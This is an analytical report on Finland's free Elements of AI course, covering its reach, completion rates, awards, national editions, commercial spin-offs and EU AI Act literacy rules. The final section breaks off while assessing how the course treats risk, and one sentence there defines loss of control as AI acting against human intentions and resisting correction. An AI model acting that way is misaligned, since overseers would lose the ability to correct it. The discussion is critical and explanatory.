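# Elements of AI: how the free Finnish course has been received and evaluated as a model for public AI education

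## What is Elements of AI, and what has it been praised for?

Elements of AI is a free online course on the basics of artificial intelligence, written for people who do not work in technology. It is a massive open online course (MOOC), which means anyone may join. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, opened it on 14 May 2018, and more than two million people have since signed up. Its admirers see it as a way to spread AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and judge AI systems without being a specialist.

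Ville Valtonen, then head of online education at Reaktor, created the original concept, according to the credits on the Elements of AI site. Teemu Roos, who leads a machine learning research group at the university, became lead instructor. He wanted voters to know enough to weigh in on how Finland should invest in AI and regulate it, MIT Technology Review reported in *A country's ambitious plan to teach anyone the basics of AI* in January 2019. Roos also argued in *Knowledge is power*, his speech at the first graduation ceremony in September 2018, that the people hold power in a democracy only if they know enough to take part in making the rules.

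The Finnish government had economic reasons too. It launched an AI strategy in 2017 to keep the country competitive as China and the United States pulled ahead. According to the European Commission's *Finland AI Strategy Report*, one of the strategy's recommendations was to use MOOCs to give the whole population, including the elderly, a basic understanding of AI.

### Content and format

Roos's *Course Description* (University of Helsinki, 2018) lists six chapters: what AI is, problem solving, real-world AI, machine learning, neural networks, and implications for society. The makers promise "no complicated math or programming", which is true of the programming, though the course does include some light mathematics. Learners draw a game tree, a diagram of every way a simple game such as tic-tac-toe could go, and use the minimax principle to find the move that leaves them best off if their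 opponent also plays as well as possible. The third chapter introduces Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, which helps learners avoid the base-rate fallacy, the error of forgetting how rare something is when judging a sign of it. Later they meet three standard ways of learning from labelled examples. The simplest, the nearest neighbour method, gives a new case the label of the old case it most resembles. The last chapter covers algorithmic bias, AI-generated content, privacy and work.

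The course uses text, illustrations and interactive exercises, but no videos. Each chapter has three long pages and should take five to ten hours, so the whole course should take 30 to 60. It is graded pass or fail, and to pass, students must complete at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half right. Graduates receive a certificate, and those with a Finnish identification number can also claim two ECTS credits (a full-time year of European university study is 60).

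*In-Depth Review*, published by Class Central, a search engine for online courses, gives the most detailed outside account of taking the course. Its reviewer, Pat Bowden, took Elements of AI in its first summer and finished in ten days. She found the objectives clearer than those of many other courses. Most of the 25 exercises allowed only one attempt, with no practice beforehand, and students complained on the forum that the system marked correct numbers wrong because of how they had typed them. Five exercises asked for short written answers, which other students marked by choosing among five faces from very sad to very happy. Some students submitted answers but never marked anyone else's, which caused a backlog, and Bowden received her certificate before anyone had marked her first answer. Staff fixed several of these faults as they came up. The single attempt is harder to defend in a course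 for beginners, who often need a wrong try or two before they see how a calculation works.

The sequel, Building AI, came out in late 2020, though Roos had said in his speech that it would come out in spring 2019. It covers the algorithms themselves. The makers recommend some knowledge of the programming language Python, but students can choose exercises that don't need it. Roos said the beginner level takes about 15 hours and earns no credits, the intermediate level takes about 30 hours and earns one credit, and the advanced level takes about 40 hours and earns two. The course is free, but an official certificate cost €50 at launch.

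### Reaktor and MinnaLearn

Descriptions of the course disagree about who made it. The University of Helsinki's company partner in spring 2018 was Reaktor, whose education team worked under the name Reaktor Education. In June 2022 that team left to form a separate company, MinnaLearn, which took over the product, the partnerships and responsibility for certificates (MinnaLearn, 2022). Valtonen became its chief executive. According to the Elements of AI site, the university's partner in spring 2018 was MinnaLearn, although MinnaLearn did not exist then.

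MinnaLearn, which now co-owns the course, is the successor to one department of Reaktor. *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, Aschemann's entry on an EU website, wrongly describes it as Reaktor under a new name. The difference matters for the awards because most of them predate the split, and the largest went to Reaktor Education alone.

### One per cent of Finland, then of Europe

In spring 2018 the university and Reaktor challenged Finnish companies to train their staff, and more than 250 pledged to do so. The course's aim, Roos said in his speech, was to "educate one per cent of the Finnish population", or about 55,000 people, by the end of the year.

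Roos announced in the same speech that they had reached the goal months early. He counted tens of thousands of people who had learned about AI from the course, plus thousands more in other organisations who had used other sources. The tens of thousands cannot all have been graduates, because three months later, in mid-December, MIT Technology Review put the number of graduates at a little over 10,500, at least 4,000 of them outside Finland. It also still described the 1% as a future goal. About 90,000 people from 57 countries had registered by the time of the ceremony. Roos's claim can be true only if registering for the course, or at least starting it, counts as being educated in AI.

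Later statements still described the project as a success but used a different verb for its goal. Fanni (2019), in *#Tekoälyaika*, wrote that the project had far surpassed its goal to educate 1% of Finns, but the only figure she gave was 160,000 registrations, with no breakdown by country. The Finnish government worded the goal more carefully in a December 2019 text, which appears in Statistics Finland's *Finnish Presidency of the Council Working Party on Statistics* (2019). It said the original goal was to have some 55,000 people "study" the basics of AI, a word closer to what a count of registrations can show.

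By then Finland had enlarged the target to "train" one per cent of EU citizens, or roughly 4.5 million people. It held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2019, and on 10 December it presented employment ministers in Brussels with a plan to offer the course free in every official EU language. The University of Helsinki (2019) valued the initiative at more than €1.5 million. Timo Harakka, Finland's employment minister, called it an intangible gift in place of the usual pens and notebooks. Elements of AI's own page about the plan, *Our goal is to educate 1% of European citizens*, uses "educate" in the heading and "train" in the text, and does not define either word.

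Progress reports did not settle the matter. In spring 2021, the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries* measured progress towards the target by enrolment, which stood at 0.055% of the EU population, and gave the share who finished separately. In the same release, the rector, Sari Lindblom, said that about 2% of Finns had "completed" the course. That would be about 110,000 people. If the EU's completion rate of 15.9% held elsewhere, the course likely had fewer graduates than that worldwide at the time. A later release from the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, uses "attended" instead, which is more believable. In that release, Valtonen called the European launch "only the first step towards the one per cent target".

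The University of Helsinki's *Finland continues its quest to teach 1 % of the world* nevertheless extended the aim to the whole world with Building AI. MinnaLearn has since adopted a version of this aim for all its courses, seeking to educate 1% of the world's population "for the future of work". Nordic Labour Journal's *Finland wants to teach the world more about AI* says that Finland has "already reached three per cent", but doesn't explain what the percentage refers to. It also gives the length of the course as half an hour. None of these statements defines the target in terms of certificates.

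### Awards, rankings and endorsements

The bodies and public figures who have honoured the course judged quite different things about it, and some of their judgments are useful. None of them reports having tested what learners knew afterwards.

The largest prize came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Reaktor Education won $250,000 in November 2019 as one of four grand prize winners in the Inclusive Innovation Challenge, in the category for skills development and opportunity matching. According to MIT News' *Inclusive Innovation Challenge recognizes startups improving the future of work*, judges at five regional events chose 20 finalists from more than 1,500 registrants. Somers (2019), in *MIT awards $1 million in 4th annual Inclusive Innovation Challenge*, describes the challenge as rewarding technology that supports an "economy that works for all". The other winners were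 a job-matching app, a lender to small shops and a crop-data service for small farmers. MIT News cited Reaktor's 230,000 registrations, the company's figures for women and for people over 45, and its use of focus groups to make the material easy to navigate, empowering and fun. This makes a fair case that the course is accessible, but focus groups of this kind can show whether people like a lesson, not whether they can still explain Bayes' rule a month later.

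The course won its German Design Award 2022 for communication design. The jury's one-sentence statement on the award's *Elements of AI* page credits the course with "friendly illustrations, rather than complicated math". The German Design Council gives these awards at several levels, and ArchDaily's *How Designers Think* counted 81 at the highest, Gold, that year. The award is good evidence that professional designers found the course attractive and approachable, which a course needs to be if it hopes to draw in people wary of technology, but the jury did not comment on whether the explanations were correct.

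The course also appears in the records of two other competitions, though not as a winner. The Index Project's *Elements of AI* page lists it as a 2021 nominee for its design award, under play and learning. The Innovation in Politics Awards honour political projects in Europe, and the Innovation in Politics Institute's *Basic AI Education* page lists Harakka as the EU scheme's project owner and Roos and Valtonen as its team, but doesn't call the scheme a winner or a finalist. By the institute's count, citizen jurors had picked 289 finalists and 33 winners from 1,500 submitted projects since 2017, so the page is best read as a record of an entry.

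*Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics of artificial intelligence*, published by the university in 2023, reports that the course ranked first among Class Central's 1,167 computer science courses in 2019. Class Central builds its yearly ranking from reviews that learners write, as Shah (2020) explains in *The Best Online Courses of All Time*, and its 2021 list drew on more than 170,000 of them. The university has also called the 2019 result a vote for the world's best computer science course, and MinnaLearn has called it an award, but there was no ballot or jury. The course's reported 2021 score of 4.8 out of 5 presumably also comes from learner reviews. These ratings show that many reviewers enjoyed the course and found it worth their time. But reviewers are self-selected, and someone who gave up in the second chapter is probably less likely to leave a review than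 someone who earned a certificate. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of knowledge, because a reader can enjoy a chapter on neural networks and feel well informed without being able to say what a neural network does.

The endorsements are even less substantial. President Sauli Niinistö was due to address the first graduates on 6 September 2018, and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a research centre that the university helped to found, later reported that he had endorsed the course. Its article, *Elements of AI becomes the most popular course at University of Helsinki*, does not quote him. On the Elements of AI site, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, says he is "very impressed" by Finland's focus on AI and its training of 1% of the population, and wishes other countries could use it as a template. The course's makers give no date or occasion for the remark.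 Pichai attended a round table on digital skills in Helsinki in September 2019, but The Nomad Today's report of that meeting, *Sundar Pichai*, does not include the remark. He was praising the goal of training 1% of the population, and he assumed that Finland had met it.

In September 2019, EU institutions chose the course for the voluntary training of their own staff, as the university announced in *The Finnish 'Elements of AI' online course trains employees of the European Union*. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, which collects training resources, also lists it as a good practice, in the entry by Aschemann that confuses Reaktor with MinnaLearn. Aschemann, who updated the entry in July 2026, commends the course for reaching broad sections of the population, combining theory with exercises and being available in many languages. She also writes that its popularity and awards underscore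 its effectiveness in education, which the juries did not claim, and she cites no study of learners. The awards she names are the German design prize, whose jury praised the illustrations, and the Class Central ranking, which is based on reviews by people who liked the course.

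## Who takes the course, how many finish, and what do they learn?

About one in eight people who register for Elements of AI finish it, which is a good result for a free online course. It is much harder to say what they learn, because nobody seems to have tested them before and after the course. The makers publish figures on learners' age and sex, but not on their schooling.

### How many finish

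A finisher is someone who has earned the certificate, which requires getting at least half of the exercises right. According to Elements of AI's *What are the requirements for completing the Introduction to AI*, every exercise has the same weight, and a written answer counts as 100% correct once it is accepted as valid. A learner who attempts all 25 exercises needs 12.5 points and gets five of them for acceptable written answers, so 7.5 points from the other 20 exercises, or 37.5%, are enough to pass. A certificate is therefore good evidence that someone worked through the material, but weaker evidence that they understood topics such as Bayes' rule.

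The rules also leave out some people who did the work. A written answer counts as complete only when its author has reviewed at least three other students' answers and received at least two good enough reviews. Giving too few reviews is the most common reason for not getting a certificate, according to the Elements of AI help pages. The figures also omit some readers, since anyone can read the material without registering.

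*Elements of AI – Teaching the Basics of AI to Everyone in Sweden* (Heintz and Roos, 2021) gives the fullest count. Both writers are insiders. Heintz ran the Linköping University course that gives Swedish students university credits for Elements of AI, and Roos is the lead instructor of Elements of AI. They reported that more than 680,000 people had started the course in its first three years, that more than 80,000 had finished, and that the worldwide completion rate was 11.9%. "Started" seems to mean "registered", because they use both words for the same Swedish total. They don't report how many of those people ever attempted an exercise.

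The completion rate was higher in Sweden, where 19.4% of the 33,184 people who registered for the national edition finished it. Heintz and Roos don't explain the gap, but Swedish learners could earn credits, and more than 100 companies there had pledged to take the course. They cite an average of 3.1% in 2017–2018 across all courses on edX, a large American MOOC platform. That comparison favours Elements of AI, because edX hosts many specialised courses that are harder than an introduction for beginners. A French public course on AI, which is closer in subject, had 32,000 participants and had issued more than 2,500 certificates, a rate of about 8%, according to *Teaching and learning in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023). Elements of AI still has a higher rate, though the two courses may have different requirements for completion.

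Other reports give somewhat different completion rates. The EU figure of 15.9% from spring 2021 is higher than the worldwide rate, and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which runs the Norwegian edition, put completion at 15–20% in its 2022 article *Elements of AI*. The latest public rate appears to be a worldwide figure of 12.4% in *Give MOOCs some credit* (Hachem, Wiggberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the Swedish credit course came about. The study cites Heintz and Roos and a 2024 article for this figure, but Heintz and Roos give 11.9%, so it presumably comes from the 2024 article.

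The rector's statement that about 2% of Finns had completed the course also cannot be right, because that would be more people than the roughly 80,000 who had finished it worldwide.

If 12.4% of the two million people now registered have finished, the course has about 248,000 graduates. This estimate assumes that people who signed up in the last few years were as likely to finish as those before them. The target of 1% of the EU's population is about 4.45 million people, so the course would be less than 6% of the way there even if every graduate lived in the EU. Awarding that many certificates at the same completion rate would take about 36 million registrations. Still, 248,000 is a lot of graduates for a course that takes 30 to 60 hours of unpaid study.

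Linköping's credit course has a much higher pass rate. Between autumn 2019 and autumn 2020, 2,606 of its 5,420 registered students passed, or 48%. This rate can be misleading because students may finish the online course before registering for credits, so some had done nearly all the work before they were counted. The 5,420 also excludes people who signed up but never registered, and the university does not record how many did. Hachem and colleagues report that by March 2024 the university had admitted 17,927 students and given credits to 8,207 of them, or 46%. Admitted students and registered students are different groups, so the two percentages don't show a decline.

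Students who missed out on the credits may still have learned about AI. Students told the university that claiming the credits took longer than working through the course material. They needed at least three accounts on four platforms, and some believed the credits would arrive automatically.

### What do they learn?

In 2020, students on the credit course rated it 4.4 out of 5 on average, and 4.65 for giving them the content they needed to reach its goals. About three quarters thought the workload matched the credits, while 18% thought the course took less time than the credits implied. Heintz and Roos give no response rate, and the scores, like the Class Central reviews, measure satisfaction.

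Measuring what people learned would require testing them before and after the course. A comparison group would help too, because anyone who has followed the news since 2022 has probably learned something about AI without taking a course. A follow-up some months later would show whether the knowledge lasted. No such study of Elements of AI learners seems to exist, at least in English.

The closest thing to a measure of what students learn is the short test that Linköping's students take to claim their credits. It has six questions, one for each chapter, and students need four points out of six to pass. They get one attempt at each version, and the university replaces the test about once a month. Passing shows that a student knew some of the material at the end, but not how much of it they knew already. It's also hard to be sure who answered. One teaching assistant told Hachem and colleagues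 that it's still an open question how to guarantee that students deserve their credits, and a course examiner described the format as a way of building trust with students. The researchers interviewed eight staff members and no students, and they list the lack of student interviews as a limitation.

The written exercises might once have been another way to judge what learners understood. Learners have to give their own definition of AI, for example, and find and discuss a news article. But in *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025) found that essays in a free online course on AI ethics changed in length and style after ChatGPT came out. They studied a different course, and a change in style does not prove that any one student had a chatbot write the answer. Still, Elements of AI also collects short texts from people working alone,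 so its written answers are probably weaker evidence of understanding than they were in 2018.

NTNU reported that the University of Helsinki had received more applications for computing degrees since the course launched, and that a larger share of them came from women. NTNU gave no numbers, and growing interest in AI could have produced the same rise without the course.

A much smaller course in Cyprus shows what an evaluation could look like. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2026) studied AI in Everyday Life, a free course that the Open University of Cyprus ran from April to June 2025. It combined short video lectures with weekly live sessions, quizzes and assignments, and had room for 400 people. Of the 343 who registered, 169 (49%) finished, completing all the required quizzes and assignments and answering the same two questionnaires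 before and after the course. Fixed dates and live teaching probably helped people finish, but they are hard to provide for two million people.

One questionnaire measured AI literacy by asking people to rate 12 statements from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.78 to 4.06. People felt better able to recognise AI in everyday products, to use it, and to judge which application suited a task (3.49 to 3.89). Scores for ethics rose only from 3.99 to 4.03, which could be chance. Yet 94% of the finishers who filled in a separate evaluation form said they could now explain the ethical and social issues that AI raises. The two questions aren't identical, but the gap is a good reason not to treat positive answers on an evaluation form as proof of learning.

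The Cypriot study has its own weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The questionnaires recorded how capable people felt, and someone who has just finished eight units of a course is likely to feel more capable however much they remember. The quizzes tested knowledge more directly, with average scores between 7.0 and 9.2 out of 10, but people took them only after watching the lectures. There was no comparison group, and people who choose to take a course on AI are already interested in the subject and may gain more from the course than the general public would. Even so, the study provides more evidence of what its 169 graduates gained than anyone has published about the graduates of Elements of AI.

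### Who takes the course?

About 40% of participants are women, which the Elements of AI site describes as more than double the average for computer science courses. About a quarter are over 45. Good News from Finland reported the same percentages when the course had about 530,000 participants. The University of Helsinki reported almost the same ones at one million, and Aschemann repeated them at two million. Each new wave of learners may have resembled the last, or the makers may have calculated the figures once and kept quoting them.

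Regional figures for the share of women conflict. NTNU stated in January 2022 that women made up more than half of participants in Sweden and Finland, but they made up only 39% on Linköping's credit course, and no more than 42% in any term. Both figures could be true if Swedish women took the online course more often than men but claimed credits less often, though the difference would have to be large. NTNU gives no source for its figure. Linköping's is more trustworthy, but it covers only people who wanted credits. For the EU as a whole, the University of Helsinki put the share of women at about 45% in spring 2021, which the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health later described as men and women being "equally interested".

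Women may finish about as often as men. In the University of Luxembourg's *To demystify and democratize AI!* (2024), the interviewer said that women made up 40% of both participants and those who pass, but gave no source. Asked why the share was so high, two members of the course team credited the course's colourful design, its language and its marketing.

Older people are also better represented than is usual for a computing course. NTNU reported that 30% of participants were over 45, and the Finnish ministry reported that nearly 12% of participants across Europe were over 65. Linköping's students had an average age of 33, and the oldest was 83. But about half of the EU's population is over 45, so older people are still under-represented.

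There seem to be no published data on the schooling of Elements of AI learners, though this is the most important figure. A course for the whole population needs to reach people who left school early, because university graduates have plenty of other ways to learn about AI. Linköping's records can't show whether it does, because the university admits only people with a high-school qualification or its equivalent. One extra question on the registration form would provide the data.

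Figures on age and sex don't show how educated the learners are. Of those who finished the Cypriot course, 59% were women and 63% were 45 or older, so it did better than Elements of AI on both measures. But 96% had a university degree, including 72% whose highest qualification was a master's, and only 3% had stopped at high school. The course was free and required no knowledge of computing, and the organisers had announced it on social media. Elements of AI recruited much more widely, so its learners may well be more mixed, but its published figures don't rule out that nearly all of them were graduates.

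### Barriers and ways around them

The course takes a lot of time and reading. Bowden, the Class Central reviewer, is a fairly fast reader who has completed more than 200 online courses, and each chapter still took her about three hours. She wrote 200 to 300 words for each of the five written answers and searched other sites to help her choose topics. Someone who hasn't written an essay since school may find the writing harder than the mathematics, especially when strangers will mark it. Heintz and Roos defend the choice of text over video by arguing that text is easier to skim and reread at one's own pace, which is true for confident readers. By contrast, the British course Living with AI is aimed at the average reading age of the public, according to AIhub (2024).

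Lack of time is probably a common reason for dropping out. Of thirteen people who gave reasons for dropping out of the Cypriot course, about two thirds said they had been too busy. That is a tiny sample, but information about people who drop out of Elements of AI is hard to find.

Swedes who want credits face further obstacles. Hachem and colleagues found that adults with foreign qualifications or old Swedish school certificates struggled to get admitted. Other applicants uploaded their Elements of AI certificate instead of proof of schooling and didn't understand why they were rejected. The university has since relaxed its language rule and now requires either Swedish or English rather than both. These obstacles don't prevent anyone from taking the online course, but people with the least conventional schooling are the most likely to miss out on the credits.

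The best argument that the course reaches beyond the well educated is that people can come to it through their employers. About 250 Finnish companies have used it to train their staff, and an employer can bring in people who would never have looked for a course on AI. Colleagues can also study together. According to the Elements of AI site, this makes the odds of finishing "significantly better", though the makers give no figures to support this. But employers choose whom to train. A bank may find it easier to spare office staff for 30 hours than a warehouse would to spare packers, and people who are retired or out of work have no employer to enrol them.

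Free access and translation also help, since people in most of Europe can take the course in their own language. One faculty administrator at Linköping told Hachem and colleagues that many workers lack the confidence to apply for an ordinary university course, and that a MOOC gives them an easier way back into education. That is plausible, but it is a university employee's view. But Norway shows that a free course in the local language does not attract people by itself. By early 2022, 12,602 people had signed up there, about 0.25% of the population, against a government goal of 2%. Helge Langseth, who led the Norwegian edition, blamed weak marketing during the pandemic and the lack of credits.

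Older people may want a different kind of course. For *AI Literacy Education for Older Adults* (2025), Tang, Song and colleagues surveyed 103 people aged 50 and over, with an average age of 64. Most were keen to learn about AI, both to benefit from it and to avoid scams and other dangers. Offered four ways of learning, 59% chose hands-on activities with AI applications over options that relied more on theory or on watching others. Elements of AI has plenty of exercises, but many of them involve working through a calculation or a diagram rather than using an AI application. The survey missed older people who don't use the internet, because a social service organisation recruited the participants by email and they answered online. It also measured how people prefer to learn, which is not always how they learn best.

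A three-hour class in Sydney in November 2024 instead introduced a general audience to AI through its history and culture, starting in the 13th century, as its tutor describes in Eight to Late's *Towards a public understanding of AI* (2024). The class sold out well in advance. Three hours is too short to teach anyone to work through a game tree or apply Bayes' rule, but it's a much smaller commitment for someone who would never sign up for 30 hours.

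## What have other countries and courses taken from it?

Most countries that have drawn on Elements of AI have adopted the course itself, translated into their own language and hosted by a local university or business group. Courses built by others that openly credit the Finnish one are harder to find. Many other courses resemble it, but a free introduction to AI for beginners is an obvious idea that different groups could easily have had independently.

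### How Sweden turned the course into university credits

Sweden translated the course, and Linköping University also offered credits for it. Hachem and colleagues used interviews with staff to reconstruct how this happened.

It began when AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, contacted a course examiner at Linköping. The examiner took the idea to the dean in January 2019 and had a positive answer by February, which was unusually fast. Funding partly explains the speed. The Swedish state pays universities for the credits their students earn, up to a ceiling, and Linköping was still below its ceiling that spring, so every student who passed would bring in money. The teaching material also already existed.

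The university still needed the right to use that material. AI Sweden acted as an intermediary at first, and later the university paid the Finnish company a yearly fee, an arrangement the researchers liken to a franchise. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, paid for the translation, and the faculty paid for the staff time to set everything up.

Admission was harder to arrange because anyone can start the online course on any day, but Sweden's national admissions system takes applications in three rounds. The system could not stay open all year, so staff moved the opening and closing dates, including those for late applications, until admission was nearly continuous. An admissions officer still has to open and close the rounds by hand.

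The next problem was how to examine thousands of people with few staff. Staff wrote the six-question test, and software marks it. They also had to match each online certificate to the right student, which was difficult because some people take the course under a nickname. A teaching assistant did not expect to get a direct link between the two systems, so they wrote a script that clicks through the pages as a person would and collects the names. The researchers describe the script as somewhat controversial. The assistant said the work would take four course assistants without automation.

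The credit course was profitable. After more than 1,000 students passed its first run, the examiner joked that it looked as if "the University was scamming the state". The university has used the income to keep the course running and to develop others. But this kind of funding pays for credits, however little they cost to award, so the profit doesn't show how much students learned.

The university and the company also disagreed about the Swedish translation. The examiner suggested improvements, but the company's translator refused any that departed from the Finnish original, because the company wanted the editions to match. The examiner changed some passages anyway to remove gender stereotypes. Both positions were reasonable, since a local teacher knows what will bother local readers, and editions that differ are harder to update together.

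Hachem and colleagues don't think other universities can simply copy Linköping. A university that has already reached its funding ceiling would earn nothing extra from such a course. Linköping also had a well-known AI researcher to lead the project, a dean who backed it, and computer scientists who could write their own scripts. The researchers doubt the project would have gone as well in a social science department. At Linköping itself, the admissions officer said the office could not handle more than a handful of online courses with special dates, and that about six of them make as much work as 18 different courses.

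One of the study's five authors led the project and was also interviewed, but took no part in analysing or writing up the results, which reduces the risk of bias. However, interviewees could ask for changes to the draft, and most had asked the interviewer to be careful, to protect their relations with colleagues. The study is probably reliable on procedure but may understate the conflicts. The exception is the IT department, which the study portrays most negatively and which the researchers did not interview.

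### National editions and how they have aged

After Finland's pledge during its EU presidency, the course spread quickly. According to Elements of AI, Latvia opened the first new edition in May 2020, nine more countries followed between September and December, and another eleven joined in spring 2021. The European Commission's translators supplied the texts, so local partners, unlike Sweden, did not have to find money for translation.

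The German-Finnish Chamber of Commerce initiated Germany's edition, Aschemann writes, and worked with Germany's chambers of industry and commerce and with appliedAI, an initiative that helps companies use AI. Chambers of commerce are sensible hosts because they already have the addresses of employers who might enrol their staff.

Some national editions have not been kept up after launch. The University of Graz was the partner for the Austrian edition, but by July 2026 nobody was actively maintaining it. The provider is looking for a new Austrian partner and meanwhile sends Austrians to the German-language version. In Ireland, where University College Cork hosts the edition, the national site in March 2026 directed visitors to the global version for the most up-to-date course.

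Two ageing editions out of more than 20 don't show that the whole network is in decline. Their readers also lose the least, since Austrians can read the German text and the Irish can read the global one in English. A Latvian or Slovene who speaks only their own language would have no other version to read. The German home page, Elements of AI's *Möchten Sie mehr über KI erfahren?*, still links to at least 20 other versions, but the links don't show whether anyone has revised those versions. All of the EU scheme's editions opened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so an unrevised one would leave out the kind of AI that most people now use.

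Local partners are still worth having because they know the audience, can promote the course under a name that people trust and, in some cases, can award credits. But a partner's interest may last only as long as its funding or one staff member's enthusiasm. Linköping has a reason to continue because the course pays for itself. A partner that hosts an edition out of goodwill has less reason to spend time revising it. One Linköping administrator raised the same worry about online courses in general, asking who updates a course and covers its running costs after a grant has paid for its development. A country that wants its own edition would do well to settle this before the launch.

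### Courses that followed the example

France has both adopted the course and built one of its own. Philippe Esling, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, leads the French edition of Elements of AI, according to the university's *Teach yourself about artificial intelligence*. Class'Code, a project with about 70 partners that teaches people about computing, launched a free online AI course in 2020 for anyone aged 15 or over. Its makers say they were inspired by Finland's plan to train 1% of its population and by the success of their own earlier material on computational thinking, so Elements of AI was a clear influence but not the only one.

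They borrowed the aim but changed the method, because they thought adults also needed to play with AI. In the first activity, learners train a small image recognition program to distinguish two kinds of picture. They then give it a picture that belongs to neither group, and find that it can't recognise what it wasn't trained on. They also test it on a familiar subject in an unfamiliar form, such as a drawing of a lion when the program was trained only on photographs.

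In a later activity, learners train a program on pictures deliberately chosen so that all the women have long hair and all the men have short hair. They watch it make mistakes, then put together a better collection. This probably teaches more about bias than a definition would, because learners cause the fault and then have to fix it. Other activities need no computer, and the makers encourage people to repeat them with family or friends. The course takes most people 10 to 20 hours, and its makers describe it as a possible first step towards more technical courses such as Elements of AI.

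More than 20,000 people joined in the first nine months, and the makers put satisfaction at over 90%. In the first three months, about 13,000 people joined, some 1,600 of them answered the first quiz and about 600 (fewer than 5%) finished, though many of the others may still have been working through the course. Only 217 people filled in the survey at the end. As with Elements of AI, the satisfaction figure largely reflects the views of people who stayed with the course.

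In the French team's surveys, 62% of participants had at least a master's degree. The course's makers acknowledge that they had hoped for a broader public but mainly reached highly educated people. The Cypriot course drew similar people.

The team found that fear was the main response to AI among its learners, and attributes this to unfamiliarity. It says that once people had trained a program and seen how easily it failed, AI seemed less mysterious, and their remaining worries were about what people would do with it. This is plausible, but it rests on the team's reading of participants' comments, without any measure of fear before and after the course. The team also admits that people whose views clashed with the course may have left. And a toy program that misidentifies a drawing of a lion is reassuring partly because it is so simple, so it's a poor guide to how worried anyone should be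 about much more capable systems.

Other courses merely look similar. OpenClassrooms' *Understanding AI* (2021) announced a course by OpenClassrooms, an online education company, and Institut Montaigne, a French think tank. The course is for anyone curious about how AI works and its risks and benefits. Elements of AI has the same audience and much the same subject, but so would almost any public course on AI, so the similarity isn't evidence of borrowing.

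The University of Helsinki also offers Ethics of AI, a free online course on the moral questions that AI raises. This sister course shows that Helsinki has stayed interested in teaching the public, but not that anyone else has followed its example.

It is unclear whether any programme from 2025 or 2026 credits Elements of AI. The newest proposal of this kind comes from Finland. In November 2026, Cedar News' *Julkistamaton tekoälyraportti esittää kansalaisille tekoälypassia* (2026) described an unpublished report that recommends an "AI passport" for citizens, a voluntary online course that schools and libraries could use. Someone involved probably thought of Elements of AI, but that is a guess. The proposal suggests that someone in Finland thinks the public needs more than Elements of AI, the country's best-known AI course, has provided.

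### From free course to staff training

MinnaLearn now also sells AI training to employers. The global Elements of AI site advertises a version of the course that companies can install in their own training systems, and Get AI Ready, which is meant to give staff AI literacy in 60 minutes. In its listing with Bett, an education technology trade fair, the company describes Get AI Ready as the work of "the Elements of AI team". Users rate Get AI Ready 4.5 out of 5, and about 80% say they are more interested in using AI at work afterwards. Neither figure measures whether users got better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

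Get AI Ready is at most a thirtieth as long as Elements of AI. An hour is enough to learn some practical rules about checking answers and protecting confidential data, but not to work through Bayes' rule. The practical rules may be more useful to many office workers, but the free course's reputation isn't evidence that Get AI Ready is good.

MinnaLearn has used the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as a selling point. In March 2026 the Irish site stated that under the Act, training was "mandatory for all staff using tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot". In *What Companies Need to Know About AI Literacy*, Valtonen (2025) told companies that they must not only offer training but also show that people had taken it and "reached the required understanding".

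Both statements referred to an earlier version of Article 4, the Act's provision on AI literacy. That version had applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. It required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The duty was real, but it fell on the employer and did not specify a course or a test. Valtonen, who heads a company that sells training, based the advice on a cautious reading of this vague rule.

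The EU has since softened the rule. The amended text came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology laws. Employers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to the stricter duty not suiting every kind of organisation and creating extra work, especially for smaller firms.

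MinnaLearn's claim that training is mandatory for all staff is now further from the law than when it was made. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that employers do not need standardised training or outside certificates, though it recommends that they keep records of what they do. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German free-course provider AI Campus, more accurately states that employers must still take AI literacy measures but do not have to guarantee a result for each person.

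The amended article also obliges the Commission and the member states to help employers, and the regulation mentions offering training as one way to do so. They could offer Elements of AI, which is already available free in every official EU language, if someone keeps the translations up to date.

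## Does the course describe the risks of AI fairly?

Elements of AI is fair about harms that AI was already causing when the course opened, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. It is less fair about loss of control, the risk that AI systems will act against human intentions and people will be unable to correct them. The course originally treated that risk mainly as a film plot, and its reasons for dismissing the risk are less convincing now.

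The sixth and last chapter, on the implications of AI, deals with risk most directly. It has a section on predicting the future, another on AI's effects on society, and a summary. A Korean software developer who blogs as 솔웅 (2018) posted the chapter's full English text with a Korean translation in June 2018, so the original wording survives. The chapter's overview page, Elements of AI's *Implications*, still listed the same three sections in November 2025.

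In September 2025, the course's section *The societal implications of AI* was almost word for word the same as in 2018, and it had nothing about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course was updated to cover language models in September 2023, according to slides that Roos presented in March 2024, but the new material presumably went into another chapter. The section on predicting the future, which covers superintelligence, has kept its title, but its wording may have changed, so criticisms of the original text may not apply to the current version.

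The section on society is dated. In 2025 learners could still read that automated helpdesks struggle to recognise speech and parse grammar. One of its two examples of AI fakery is Lyrebird, a program that imitates a voice from a few minutes of recordings but still sounds robotic. Someone who takes that as current could be too trusting when a scammer uses a cloned voice to phone and ask for money.

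### Bias, privacy and jobs

Work gets the most space in the section on society, at nearly 1,000 words. Bias gets about 600, privacy about 550 and faked evidence a little over 200.

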